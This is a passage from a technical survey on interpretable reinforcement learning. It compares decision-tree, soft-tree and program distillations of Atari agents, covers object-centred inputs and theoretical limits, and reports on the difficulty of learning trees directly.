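where $N_i$ of the $N$ samples fall into leaf $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of their advantages, $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the tree's structure, and $\lambda$, set to 0.05, determines how heavily size counts. The first term rewards leaves whose samples have similar advantages, and the second penalises every extra split.

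The table gives the number of leaves for each combination.

| Input | Learner | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | CART | 1,007 | 705 | 642 |
| Latent features | CART | 212 | 507 | 448 |
| Object features | CART | 204 | 375 | 315 |
| Latent features | Monte Carlo search | 61 | 85 | 85 |
| Object features | Monte Carlo search | 62 | 76 | 83 |

In Flappy Bird, changing CART's input from pixels to object features divides the number of leaves by 4.9, and then changing the learner divides it by a further 3.3. In Space Invaders the two factors are 1.9 and 4.9, and in Assault they are 2.0 and 3.8. Object features therefore reduced the number of leaves by a larger factor than the new learner did in Flappy Bird, but by a smaller one in the two Atari games.

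This division depends on making the changes in that order. The reverse order would require running the new search on raw pixels, which was computationally intractable. The experiment therefore does not show how small a pixel tree could be with a good search, though the toy example shows that for some rules even a perfect search would not help.

Most surprisingly, the fourth row of the table shows that with the better search, ordinary latent features gave trees about as small as object features did (61 leaves against 62, 85 against 76, and 85 against 83). Compressing the image clearly matters for tree size, but dividing it into objects made little further difference once the search was good, so the case for object features has to rest on accuracy and on what the features mean to a reader.

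Some of the gain from the search may come from when it stops splitting. CART had no penalty for tree size and could keep splitting as long as each leaf held at least ten samples. But when the researchers compared the learners at equal numbers of leaves, up to 30, the new search still predicted the advantages best.

The object features may have had a weaker effect in the Atari games because there were too few masks. The researchers used three masks in every game, and one went to the background. In Space Invaders, this left two for the rows of aliens, the barriers, the bullets and the player's ship.

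All the trees in the table may also be larger than a policy requires. In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) argue that fitting action values accurately leads to much larger trees than necessary. If moving up has an advantage of 0.2 in one state and 0.9 in another, a tree that predicts advantages should put the two states in separate leaves, but a policy can put them in the same leaf as long as up is the best action in both. Their method trains tree policies directly and adds a split only when it would raise the policy's expected return by enough.

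### How accurate are the smaller trees?

Liu, Sun and colleagues measured fidelity mainly by variance reduction, the amount by which sorting the samples into leaves reduces the variance of their advantages:

$$\text{VR} = \operatorname{Var}(y) - \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\,\sigma_i^2$$

Here $y$ is the advantage the agent assigns. If half the samples had an advantage of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the variance would be 0.09, and a single test that separated the halves perfectly would reduce the variance by 0.09.

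In Flappy Bird, the new search on object features scored about the same as CART on raw pixels (0.0853 against 0.0851) with about a sixteenth as many leaves. It scored higher than CART in Space Invaders (0.0537 against 0.0496) and Assault (0.0753 against 0.0479). Under the same search, object features also outperformed ordinary latent features by 9% to 14%.

These figures are hard to judge without the total variance. Adding a tree's mean squared error to its variance reduction gives a rough total of about 0.1 in each game. By this estimate, the small object-based trees account for about 83% of the variation in Flappy Bird, 67% in Space Invaders and 73% in Assault. They leave out much of what the agent computes, particularly in the two Atari games.

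A different error measure can also reverse the ranking. In Assault, the small object tree has a lower root mean square error than CART on pixels (0.165 against 0.259) but a higher mean absolute error (0.115 against 0.093). Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so the object tree seems to avoid the worst errors while being further off on average.

The most accurate trees in Flappy Bird used raw pixels. M5, an older method that the 2018 study also used for comparison, reached a variance reduction of 0.0959 with 1,144 leaves. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that some latent features don't distinguish states well enough to predict action values, so a huge pixel tree can pick up details that the compression loses. A version of M5 with a linear formula in each leaf had the lowest root mean square error, 0.085. It had only 612 leaves, fewer than the CART tree, but leaf count understates its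 complexity because each formula has a weight for every input. The whole tree contains about 30 million weights, over forty times as many as the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues.

These measures apply to predicted advantages, not decisions. An error of 0.115 is harmless if the agent's best action leads by 1, but it can easily change the choice if the lead is 0.05. The researchers did not test the trees in the games, and the 2018 experiments on Mountain Car had already shown that a closer match to the Q-values can come with a lower return.

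### Can people read the object tree?

Rules in the new trees still refer to variables by number. One path in the Flappy Bird tree predicts an advantage of 0.23 if the action is "down", the first variable of the third object is at least 0.12 and its fourth variable is at least 0.71. To find out what a variable means, the researchers vary it from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others fixed, and use the network to generate an image at each step. Varying the first variable of the third object changed the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. The third variable of the second object controlled the length of the left pillar.

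The same drawing step can show what a test in the tree separates. After one of the first splits, the researchers drew the average bird on each side. The bird was closer to the upper pillar on the side where the tree predicted larger advantages for moving down. This makes sense, because moving down avoids the pillar.

They also set the distance variable to zero, drew the altered images and gave them to the original agent. The prediction for the path above fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This is better evidence about the agent than the tree alone, because the agent itself evaluated the altered images.

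Liu, Sun and colleagues go further and interpret the tree's splits as causal relations, arguing that their latent variables are independent. Independence seems doubtful for the two variables just described, since a longer pillar will often bring its tip closer to the bird.

A named variable is of limited use if its meaning changes each time the network is trained. The researchers checked for this by training each network twice and matching up the variables from the two runs. Ordinary autoencoders showed no sign of learning the same variables both times. Dividing the image into objects and supplying the action and reward made the variables match more closely. The number of leaves doesn't measure this advantage of object features.

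In interviews to test readability on Flappy Bird, 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities saw saliency maps, super-pixels from a tree over raw pixels, and images of the object variables changing. For each method, they chose the features it captured from a list of five. All 12 recognised what the object variables meant, while seven did so for the saliency maps and four for the super-pixels. Ten ranked the object tree first, and two preferred the saliency map because they found it more straightforward. All 12 ranked the super-pixels last.

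The recognition result is encouraging, but the ranking is weaker evidence. Participants read in the question that the object tree had fewer than 100 nodes and the pixel tree more than 1,000, so they could have ranked the pixel tree lower for its size alone, without finding it confusing. Nobody had to work through a tree by hand or predict the agent's next move, which would have tested simulatability. The object trees have 62 to 83 leaves, about two to three times the limit for the swing-up tree, which was already hard to interpret in full, but a single path through a balanced tree of that size takes only six or seven tests.

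Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes longer than CART to choose each split, even with a compressed input and many searches running in parallel. They also acknowledge that the latent features are not guaranteed to have a clear meaning in every game.

### Soft trees: a picture at every node

Another approach keeps the pixels but makes each test a weighted sum of all of them, as in the second solution to the toy example. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, developed such a tree for classifying images. Node $i$ has one weight for each pixel, together called a filter and written $\mathbf{w}_i$, and sends the image $\mathbf{x}$ to the right with probability

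$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice closer to a firm yes or no. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers.

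Every branch is a matter of degree, so a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. This lets the whole tree learn at once, by the same gradual adjustment that trains a neural network, whereas CART fixes its tests one at a time. The designer chooses the depth in advance. Frosst and Hinton also penalised nodes that sent nearly all images down the same branch, because such nodes tended to stop learning.

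The explanation for an answer is the list of filters on the path to the leaf with the highest probability. Averaging over all the leaves gives slightly more accurate answers, but the explanation then involves every filter in the tree.

"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" reports a test on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A tree of depth 8 classified 94.45% of the test images correctly when trained only on the true labels. When also trained on a neural network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. Explaining one of the distilled tree's answers takes eight filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights in total. With the Atari input of 28,224 numbers, eight filters would contain about 226,000 weights.

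Whether a person can read these filters depends on the picture they form. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only had to tell a 3 from an 8. Its filter responded to the two areas where extra strokes would close the 3 into an 8, which is easy to see and understand. In a tree trained on Connect 4 positions, the first filter separated games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

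A Connect 4 board has fixed squares, and MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given place in the image plays much the same role every time, which helps the filters. In an Atari game, the objects move. A filter can respond to brightness at particular places but cannot follow the bird, and comparing two moving objects may take several filters working together, as the ball-and-paddle example showed. Frosst and Hinton argue that each decision is made at a level the reader can engage with directly, but this is much less convincing for moving objects than for centred digits.

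Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a reinforcement-learning policy for a Mario game into soft trees and examined which parts of the input led to which actions. They called the results preliminary steps. According to the blog review *Weekly Readings #14* (2020), each frame was represented as a 10 by 10 grid rather than an ordinary image. Each cell held a number for the kind of object there, such as 0 for empty space and 11 for ground.

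This makes the input far smaller but the filters harder to interpret, because a weighted sum treats code 11 as eleven times code 1, although the numbers are only labels. According to the review, the interpretation of the filters was only partly convincing, the trees played significantly worse than the original agent, and extra depth helped only slightly.

### Cascading trees and the cost of simplifying a filter

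In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the number of weights with a cascading decision tree, which splits the work between two soft trees. The first selects a set of linear formulas that turn the state into a few intermediate features. The second chooses the action by testing weighted sums of those features.

Sharing features between nodes can reduce the number of weights. If $M$ nodes each apply their own filter to $R$ inputs, they need $M \times R$ weights. If they share $K$ intermediate features, they need $M \times K + K \times R$ in the simplest case. For 15 nodes and 28,224 pixels, two shared features would reduce about 423,000 weights to about 56,000. But each feature would still be a filter with 28,224 weights to interpret.

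The experiments were far from that scale, covering Mountain Car, cart-pole and Lunar Lander, which have two, four and eight state variables. On cart-pole, a cascading tree trained directly by reinforcement learning came close to a known hand-written rule, which pushes right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive, and left otherwise. This rule is very readable because it uses only two meaningful variables, and a formula containing thousands of pixels would be much harder to read.

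People often simplify a soft tree by keeping only the variable with the largest weight at each node, which turns it into an ordinary tree. Ding and colleagues measured how this affects trees that imitate another controller. On a version of cart-pole with a maximum return of 500, the return of a soft tree of depth 3 fell from 500 to 42.5, and its agreement with the original controller fell from 94.5% to 50.0%, no better than guessing between two actions. A cascading tree with two levels in each part did much better, with a return of 488.8 after simplification, though its agreement fell from 96.6% to 81.9%. On Lunar Lander, which has eight variables, the best cascading tree's return fell from 199.5 to 7.1. If the method loses this much with eight variables, it is unlikely to work for an image, where it would keep one pixel per node and so bring back the single-pixel tests that made the tree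 too large.

The same experiments raise a problem for using any of these trees as explanations. For Lunar Lander, the trees imitated a hand-written rule that the researchers could express as a tree, so they had a correct explanation for comparison. They measured the distance between the weights of different trees. Soft trees of depth 4 from repeated runs were 0.50 apart on average, although they had learned from the same data in the same way. On average, they were 0.84 from the true rule, not much closer than they were to a random tree (0.92). Yet these trees chose the same action as the rule in about 85% of states.

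Different weights can produce similar behaviour, so the trees can still be good controllers. But someone who read one to learn how the original agent worked would probably learn the wrong rule, and a second training run might suggest a different one. Ding and colleagues conclude that current methods of imitating an agent with tree models are not suitable for interpreting it. Their evidence comes from soft trees on small tasks, so the conclusion may not hold for all forms of distillation.

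Soft trees can work with real Atari frames if their nodes become more complicated. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, note that earlier soft-tree policies used only low-dimensional, non-visual inputs. They used soft trees to learn a reward function, rather than a policy, from people's preferences between clips. For high-dimensional inputs, each node passes the image through a convolutional layer, a set of small pattern detectors that slide across the image, and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The detectors can recognise a shape wherever it appears, but the node no longer corresponds to a single picture. To show what a node does, Kalra and Brown therefore sort game states by their probability of going left and leave the reader to look for the pattern.

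A larger network can also process the image before it reaches the tree. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which trains soft trees to plan bridge maintenance, allows for this but points out that the network's hidden features would then need a separate explanation. The tree could be short and every step in it easy to follow, but the network would still be the hard part to explain.

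## Do small models still fail when pixels are replaced by a list of objects?

Replacing pixels with a list of objects solves only part of the problem. A decision tree over raw pixels has far too many variables, and none of them means much by itself. A list of objects is much smaller, and a reader can understand an entry such as "ball, 80 pixels from the left". So far, small models over such lists have succeeded in Pong but not in Seaquest, a busier Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers.

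### How OCAtari finds the objects

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a software package that runs Atari games and keeps a list of the objects on the screen alongside the usual image. Each entry gives the object's category, position, width, height and colour, and sometimes an extra property, such as the direction a skier is facing. The paper defines an object as something small that the player can interact with, so walls and mazes belong to the background.

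The package can obtain this list from the image by looking for known colours in known places. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but it always stays within one part of the screen, so the package can tell them apart by location. This method misses objects that are blinking or hidden behind others.

The package can also read the objects from the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes. To find out what each byte does, the researchers tracked objects with the colour method while people and trained agents played, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also changed bytes by hand and watched the effect on the screen. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours, and it can follow blinking objects. But a robot's camera has no such memory, so an agent in the real world would need a learned object detector.

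To check that a policy can work from these lists, Delfosse and colleagues trained small networks on the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. For Pong's two paddles and ball, that makes 12 numbers instead of 28,224 pixel values. On eight games, these networks played at least as well as networks trained on pixels.

In other games the list leaves out things a player needs, such as the mazes in Ms. Pac-Man. *Frog Soup* (2025), which tests language models on the road-crossing game Frogger, notes that the list does not show where the road ends and the river begins, or where the frog's five home bases are. The entries can also be wrong. *PoE-World* (2025), which learns models of games written as programs, had to correct errors in how the package detected objects in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

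The object list seems less reliable in Seaquest than in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory method with the colour method while a trained agent played, and counted an object as matched if the two methods placed it within five pixels of the same spot. The memory method matched 98.8% of the objects that the colour method found in Pong, but 81.3% in Seaquest, where nearly one object in five was missing or in the wrong place.

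### Forty thousand small policies

User studies of readability are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate reading effort without any readers. They took neural networks that had already learned a range of tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games with object-centred states, and distilled them into four kinds of model:

- linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the state variables
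- ordinary decision trees
- oblique trees, in which a single test can use a weighted sum of several variables
- small neural networks

They then rewrote every policy as plain sequential code, with each comparison, multiplication and addition as a separate step. Otherwise, comparing running times would be unfair, because standard software does many of a network's multiplications at once but runs a tree's tests one at a time.

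The researchers measured how long the rewritten policies took to compute an action and how large the programs were. These measures correspond roughly to the two aspects of simulatability that Lipton distinguishes for trees, respectively the work of following one decision and the work of understanding the whole policy. A large but well-balanced tree does well on inference time and badly on size, while a linear model has to use all its weights for every decision.

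Some of the small policies solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and the running-robot task half-cheetah, whose state has 17. None solved Seaquest, which has 180. On some tasks the simpler model matched or beat the network. Ringer and Tokic found the same with their Lunar Lander tree, and suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler model generalised better. They also found that some tasks don't need a large tree. Their Mountain Car trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, although the limit went up to 2,048.

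Kohler and colleagues also analysed which properties of a task best predict how hard its policies are to read. State dimension was the strongest predictor on both measures, with an importance score of 80.87 for inference time and 35.52 for program size.

Part of this link arises because a linear policy needs one weight for each pair of state variable and action. Pong, with 20 variables and six actions, needs 120 weights. Seaquest, with 180 variables and 18 actions, needs 3,240, or 27 times as many. The larger state accounts for a factor of nine and the extra actions for a factor of three. Small networks also need more weights as the state grows, since every input has its own weights in the first layer. Trees with a fixed maximum size avoid this growth, because a path through a tree of 127 nodes has at most 63 tests, whether the state has four variables or 180.

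Neither measure accounts for what the variables mean, so code with anonymous variables would score the same as code with named ones. The scores reflect the number of variables and the complexity of the policy, and a person may find a policy much harder to read than its score suggests.

### How much does the Seaquest result show?

The failure in Seaquest applies only to the model sizes that Kohler and colleagues tested, and they limited trees to 128 nodes. VIPER played Pong almost perfectly with a tree of that size, but its tree for half-cheetah was many times larger. A Seaquest tree with a thousand nodes might play well, but few people would call it readable.

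Atari games also account for only about 400 of the roughly 40,000 fitted policies, or 1%, so the importance scores come mostly from other tasks. It would be risky to conclude from these scores that small policies fail in Seaquest because the input has many dimensions.

Seaquest is also harder than Pong in other ways. *TextAtari* (2025), a benchmark that has language models play Atari games from text descriptions, lists the Seaquest player's tasks as managing the oxygen supply, balancing rescue against combat and survival, watching for threats from both sides, and deciding when surfacing is worth the risk. In Pong, keeping the paddle level with the ball is nearly enough. A policy for Seaquest might therefore need many rules even if a few numbers could describe the whole game.

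A better test would add objects without changing the rules. *PoE-World* created a suitable game for a different purpose by overlaying three games of Pong, with one paddle for the player, three opponents and three balls. If small trees failed there, the number of objects would be a much more likely cause.

Dimension is also a poor guide to tree size among tasks with similar numbers of variables. Half-cheetah has fewer variables than Pong, yet Ringer and Tokic's large tree performed far worse than the network on half-cheetah, which they attributed to the limit on leaves. Kohler and colleagues did find small policies that solve half-cheetah, but they distilled different networks and did not restrict themselves to ordinary trees. A robot's motors need smoothly varying forces. A weighted sum can supply these directly, while an ordinary tree has to approximate them in steps, with a separate leaf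 for each step. A linear policy for half-cheetah needs only 102 weights and six constants to control its six motors.

### One rule about many enemies

A simple rule about objects can require an enormous tree. Suppose a submarine should dive if any enemy is within five pixels of its depth, and otherwise stay where it is. The state contains the depth of the submarine and of each enemy.

With one enemy, an oblique tree needs two tests: is the enemy less than five pixels below the submarine, and is it less than five pixels above? With two enemies, the tree has to check the second whenever the first is out of range. But the first can be out of range above or below, and these cases lie on different branches, so each branch needs its own copy of the tests for the second enemy. That makes six tests. Each further enemy doubles the number of copies, and for $n$ enemies the tree has

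$$2\,(2^n - 1)$$

tests. Five enemies take 62 tests and twelve take 8,190.

Rearranging the tests can't prevent this growth. If a leaf contains two states, it also contains every state on the straight line between them. Suppose an enemy is ten pixels above the submarine in one state and ten pixels below it in another. Both states are safe, but halfway between them the enemy is at exactly the submarine's depth, so they need separate leaves. With $n$ enemies, each either above or below, there are $2^n$ such states, and "stay" needs at least one leaf for each. Six enemies therefore require at least 64 leaves for "stay" and one for "dive". A tree with 65 leaves has 129 nodes, one more than the limit in the experiments of Kohler and colleagues.

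The example shows why a list of objects can be easy for a person to understand but awkward to use in a tree. A person can say "if any enemy is level with you, dive" however many enemies there are, while a tree needs a separate test for each one. A real policy can be less exact than this rule, and a tree that occasionally gets a rare arrangement of enemies wrong may still score well.

One remedy is to add a better variable. If the state included the difference in depth between the submarine and the nearest enemy, a single test would be enough. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal use a similar variable, the distance to the nearest target. But somebody has to devise such variables for each task, and choosing them well already solves part of the problem the policy is meant to solve.

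Another remedy is to use programs, which can loop over a list of objects. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model repeatedly revises a Python program that reads OCAtari's objects, using a record of play and written feedback. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to six games, including Seaquest. Its Pong program has a function that predicts where the ball will arrive, allowing for bounces off the walls. Both projects gave the language model an outline of functions suited to each game, so people supplied some of the programs' structure.

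*Code to Control* (2026) shows that such programs can play well. For six Atari games, a language model wrote programs that take OCAtari's objects as input. On every game, they scored higher than networks trained for 100,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. That is little training for Atari, and with much more, PPO caught up on some games, but the programs stayed ahead on half of the six. The programs are new policies rather than copies of a trained agent, so they don't explain how any network plays. A program with many special cases can also be as hard to follow as a large tree. Still, the scores are good evidence that readable policies need not have the limits of small trees.

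### Is a readable policy too hard to compute?

In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) compare learning an interpretable policy to program synthesis, the task of finding a program that meets a given specification. They point out that program synthesis is NP-hard and conclude that there may be a trade-off between how interpretable a policy is and how well the method for finding it scales.

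If a problem is NP-hard, a fast algorithm for every case of it would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists doubt such algorithms exist.

The search might take a lot of computation because the number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of variables. For example, a tree with three full levels has seven tests. If each test compares one variable with one of ten thresholds, four variables give 40 possible tests and about 160 billion ways to fill the tree. With 180 variables, there are 1,800 possible tests and about $6 \times 10^{22}$ ways to fill the tree, which is far too many to try even before choosing actions for the leaves.

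But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a family of problems, and Seaquest is a single case that may be easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet solvers routinely find the best route through thousands of real cities. The result also concerns only how hard it is to find a short policy, not whether one exists for a given game. A clever search might quickly find a small tree that plays Seaquest well, but only if there is one.

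Practical methods also avoid the hard version of the problem. CART, for example, is fast even with many variables because it doesn't look for the smallest tree. Kohler and colleagues could fit tens of thousands of policies with so little computation only because they did not insist on the best possible one. *Code to Control* used just 120 calls to a language model for its six games. NP-hardness is therefore a good reason not to expect a method that always finds the shortest policy, but it is little help in predicting results on any particular game. Glanois and colleagues themselves note, as a reason for optimism, that earlier research found simple linear policies, tuned by random search, could compete with deep reinforcement learning.

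### When distillation is provably efficient

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) notes that finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, and that distilling a network into a tree remains NP-hard if one can only feed the network inputs and observe its outputs. DAgger uses the original agent in just this way, and VIPER does the same but also uses the agent's Q-values.

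Boix-Adserà's own theorem shows how to do better by looking inside the network. He measures a surrogate's error as one minus its fidelity on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. The theorem assumes that all inputs are yes-or-no values and that the network already behaves exactly like some decision tree. It also assumes that the network's internal values reveal the steps of that tree in a simple way. For every path $S$ that starts at the root, there must be a list of weights $w_S$, not too large, such that

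$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x)$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of the network's neuron values on input $x$, and $\mathrm{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if $x$ passes every test on the path and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of these values has to show whether the input has reached a given point in the tree. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store meaningful features as weighted sums of neuron values.

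The algorithm first searches for the paths. It starts with single tests and checks whether a weighted sum of the neurons can reproduce each one. It discards the tests that fail, extends the others by one test, and checks again. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of paths can pass, which keeps the search manageable. The algorithm then builds the best tree it can from the remaining paths.

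The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree and a few other quantities, including $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth. This factor is modest for a shallow tree but large for a deep one. It disappears if all combinations of inputs are equally likely, which is never true of the states in a game.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks that had learned random trees with 100 inputs and depths from two to five. At depth five, the most thorough search checked about 540,000 paths, or 0.02% of all possible paths. It recovered four of the five trees with no measurable error and agreed with the fifth on 97% of inputs. With only about 8,000 checks, agreement fell to between 69% and 81%.

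He also shows that if a surrogate can match the network as closely as one likes, the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, is on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$. For an error of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, that is around 300 states, regardless of the state dimension.

These results show that having many variables does not by itself mean that distillation will be slow or need a lot of data. But an Atari agent is unlikely to meet the conditions exactly. Object positions are not yes-or-no values, though they can be converted by comparing each one with a series of thresholds. With 100 thresholds for each of Seaquest's 180 numbers, the algorithm would have 18,000 inputs to search. The networks in the experiments had learned from trees, but a game-playing network learned from rewards and may not compute anything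 like a tree. The theorem also applies only to error on a fixed distribution of inputs, so it does not rule out drift during play.

The theorem applies only if a small tree exists. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree can express, and suggests distilling them into other kinds of simple model. In the example of the single lit pixel, there is no small exact tree for any algorithm to find. Trees with up to 128 nodes failed on Seaquest's list of objects, but a somewhat larger tree might be enough.

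## Why not train an interpretable agent from scratch?

The tree that imitates an expert most closely is not always the best tree for the task. A small tree has few leaves, and distillation may use some of them to copy choices that do not affect the return. A tree trained directly on the reward is not optimized to match those choices. It is also the policy in use, so there is no other agent for it to misrepresent.

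*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) demonstrates the weakness of imitation in a two-by-two grid of squares. The agent can move left, right, up or down. The goal is the bottom-right square, where the agent stays whatever it does and earns one point per step. The state consists of $x$, which is 0.5 in the left column and 1.5 in the right, and $y$, which is 0.5 in the bottom row and 1.5 in the top. A perfect policy needs only one test: if $x$ is at most 1, the agent moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

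Suppose an expert moves right in the left column, down in the top-right square, and left in the goal. Its return is perfect because all actions in the goal are equally good. But a tree with one test has only two leaves, so it cannot reproduce all three of the expert's actions. The perfect tree differs from the expert only in the goal. A tree that moves right if $x$ is at most 1 and left otherwise also differs in one square, the top-right one, but an agent that follows it from the top row moves back and forth between the two top squares forever. If the test set consists of states the expert visits, this bad tree has higher fidelity than the perfect one, because the expert spends nearly all its time in the goal.

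Kohler and colleagues trained experts for this world in 100 runs of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience, and every run converged to an optimal policy. But DAgger and VIPER extracted a perfect one-test tree more often when the expert broke ties between actions at random than when it took the first tied action on a fixed list. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found a perfect tree. Random tie-breaking is an easy fix in a world of four squares, but in a larger task it is hard to know which details of the expert's behavior matter.

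### Building a tree by asking questions

In 2021, Topin, Milani and colleagues proposed a way for ordinary reinforcement learning to build a tree. They enlarge the original task into what they call an iterative bounding Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) At each step, the agent can either act in the original task or ask whether one state variable is at or below some threshold. Its policy may not use the $p$ state variables themselves, only a lower and an upper bound for each:

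$$o = (L_1, U_1, \ldots, L_p, U_p)$$

Testing whether variable $j$ is at most $v$ lowers $U_j$ to $v$ if true and raises $L_j$ to $v$ if false. The test does not affect the original task and earns the agent a fixed reward $\zeta$ chosen by the designer. When the agent acts in the original task, the bounds reset to their widest values.

Suppose the agent starts in the top-left of the four squares. The initial bounds are (0, 2, 0, 2), which means only that both coordinates lie between 0 and 2. The agent tests whether $x$ is at most 1. It is, so the bounds become (0, 1, 0, 2), and the agent moves right. The bounds then reset to (0, 2, 0, 2), which no longer shows which column the agent is in. The agent repeats the test, which shows that $x$ is above 1, and moves down into the goal, having taken four steps in total, two tests and two moves.

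To read the tree off such a policy, we start with the widest bounds and look up the policy's choice. If the choice is a question, it becomes a node with one branch for each answer, and we repeat the lookup with the bounds that follow from each answer. If it is a move in the original task, it becomes a leaf. Here the result is the perfect one-test tree.

The reward $\zeta$ for each test controls the size of the tree. Each test takes a step that the agent could have used to collect a point in the goal, so if $\zeta$ is zero or negative, the best tree has no tests and always makes the same move. If $\zeta$ is above 1, the agent gets more reward from testing forever than from the goal. For values in between, the tree with one test is best.

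### Four squares that look the same

The method must hide the coordinates from the policy, because an agent that could see them would not need to query them. But without them, the policy can't tell the four squares apart at the start of a decision. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task partially observable. An agent in such a task can usually compensate by remembering what it saw earlier, but this one can't, because a tree starts again from the root at every decision. The policy also has to be deterministic, since a random one would produce a random tree. The agent therefore needs the best deterministic memoryless policy, meaning one that depends only on the current bounds.

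Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all the rules of the task. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations, there are $|A|^{|O|}$ policies. The four-square world has six actions, made up of four moves and one question for each of the two coordinates. Each coordinate can be unknown, low or high, which gives nine observations and $6^9$, or about 10 million, policies. A computer could check them all. A third coordinate with its own question would raise the number to $7^{27}$, or about $7 \times 10^{22}$.

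NP-hardness doesn't explain why an algorithm would fail in a world this small. A better explanation comes from how the agent values an observation:

$$V^{\pi}(o) = \sum_{s} P^{\pi}(s \mid o)\, V^{\pi}(s, o)$$

Here $P^{\pi}(s \mid o)$ is how often the agent is in state $s$ when it observes $o$. These frequencies depend on the policy. When the agent changes its action after one observation, it also changes how often it visits each square, which changes the values of its other observations. Q-learning adjusts one value at a time and cannot control these side effects.

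The best policy overall may also do poorly from a particular square. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formulas give a return of 99 for an agent that starts in the top-right square and always moves down, and about 74 for the one-test tree, which spends half its steps on its test. Averaged over the four starting squares, the tree's return is still about 74, but the return from always moving down falls to about 50 because that policy never reaches the goal from the left column. A policy that chooses right or down at random with equal probability has a higher average than both, about 98.5. It always reaches the goal eventually and spends no steps on tests, but it is not a deterministic tree.

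Kohler and colleagues ran each of six algorithms 100 times at each of 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which always makes the same move. At $\zeta = 0.5$, Q-learning produced such a tree in nearly all of its runs.

They then fixed $\zeta$ at 0.5 and ran Q-learning ten times with each of 192 combinations of settings. It found the best one-test tree in 3% of runs. It found an optimal policy in 50% of runs both in the ordinary four-square task, without questions, and when the agent could ask questions but also see the coordinates. The failures therefore come from hiding the coordinates, not from adding questions.

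The 3% is an average over good and bad settings. A specialised version of Q-learning uses the coordinates during training but produces a policy that doesn't need them, and with its best settings it succeeded in all ten runs. So the task can be learned, but the researchers had to search 768 combinations to find good settings, and they could recognise success only because they already knew the best tree.

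Kohler and colleagues also tested a task in which partial observability does no harm. The agent labels four points as red or green, and the next point is random whatever the label, so its choices do not affect how often it meets each point. They show that this task can be rewritten as an ordinary, fully observable one. The algorithms reliably learned the best tree. Both this task and the four-square world have two variables and four states, so high dimension cannot explain the difference in results.

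The method also did badly on cart-pole. Topin and colleagues had reported that it matched imitation for trees with at most two levels of tests. In a repeat by Kohler and colleagues, the best version of the method averaged 139 out of 200, against 185 for a typical tree from imitation and 200 for the best VIPER tree. A few direct runs did well, the best scoring 175, but the most common trees scored about 10 because they repeated one action or one test forever. The repeat was not exact because Topin and colleagues don't explain how they limited the depth of their trees, though Kohler and colleagues tried 12 versions of the enlarged task. Kohler and colleagues advise the field to concentrate on imitation, or on trees whose shape is fixed in advance.

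### What images add

An Atari agent with one question per pixel would have 7,056 questions to choose from for a single 84-by-84 frame, and 28,224 for all four frames. If it explored by choosing at random among the 7,056 questions and Pong's six actions, it would make a move in the game about once every 1,177 steps. If each pixel can be unknown, dark or lit, a single frame has $3^{7056}$ possible observations, a number with more than 3,000 digits, whereas the four-square world has nine possible observations.

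The best tree may also need a very long series of tests. In the earlier example of a single lit pixel, the longest path has 3,528. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes after that many tests is discounted to less than a trillionth of its original size, so the agent would have almost no reason to finish them. A discount factor much closer to 1 would strengthen that incentive but would not reduce the number of tests. These difficulties do come from high dimension, and they add to those caused by partial observability.

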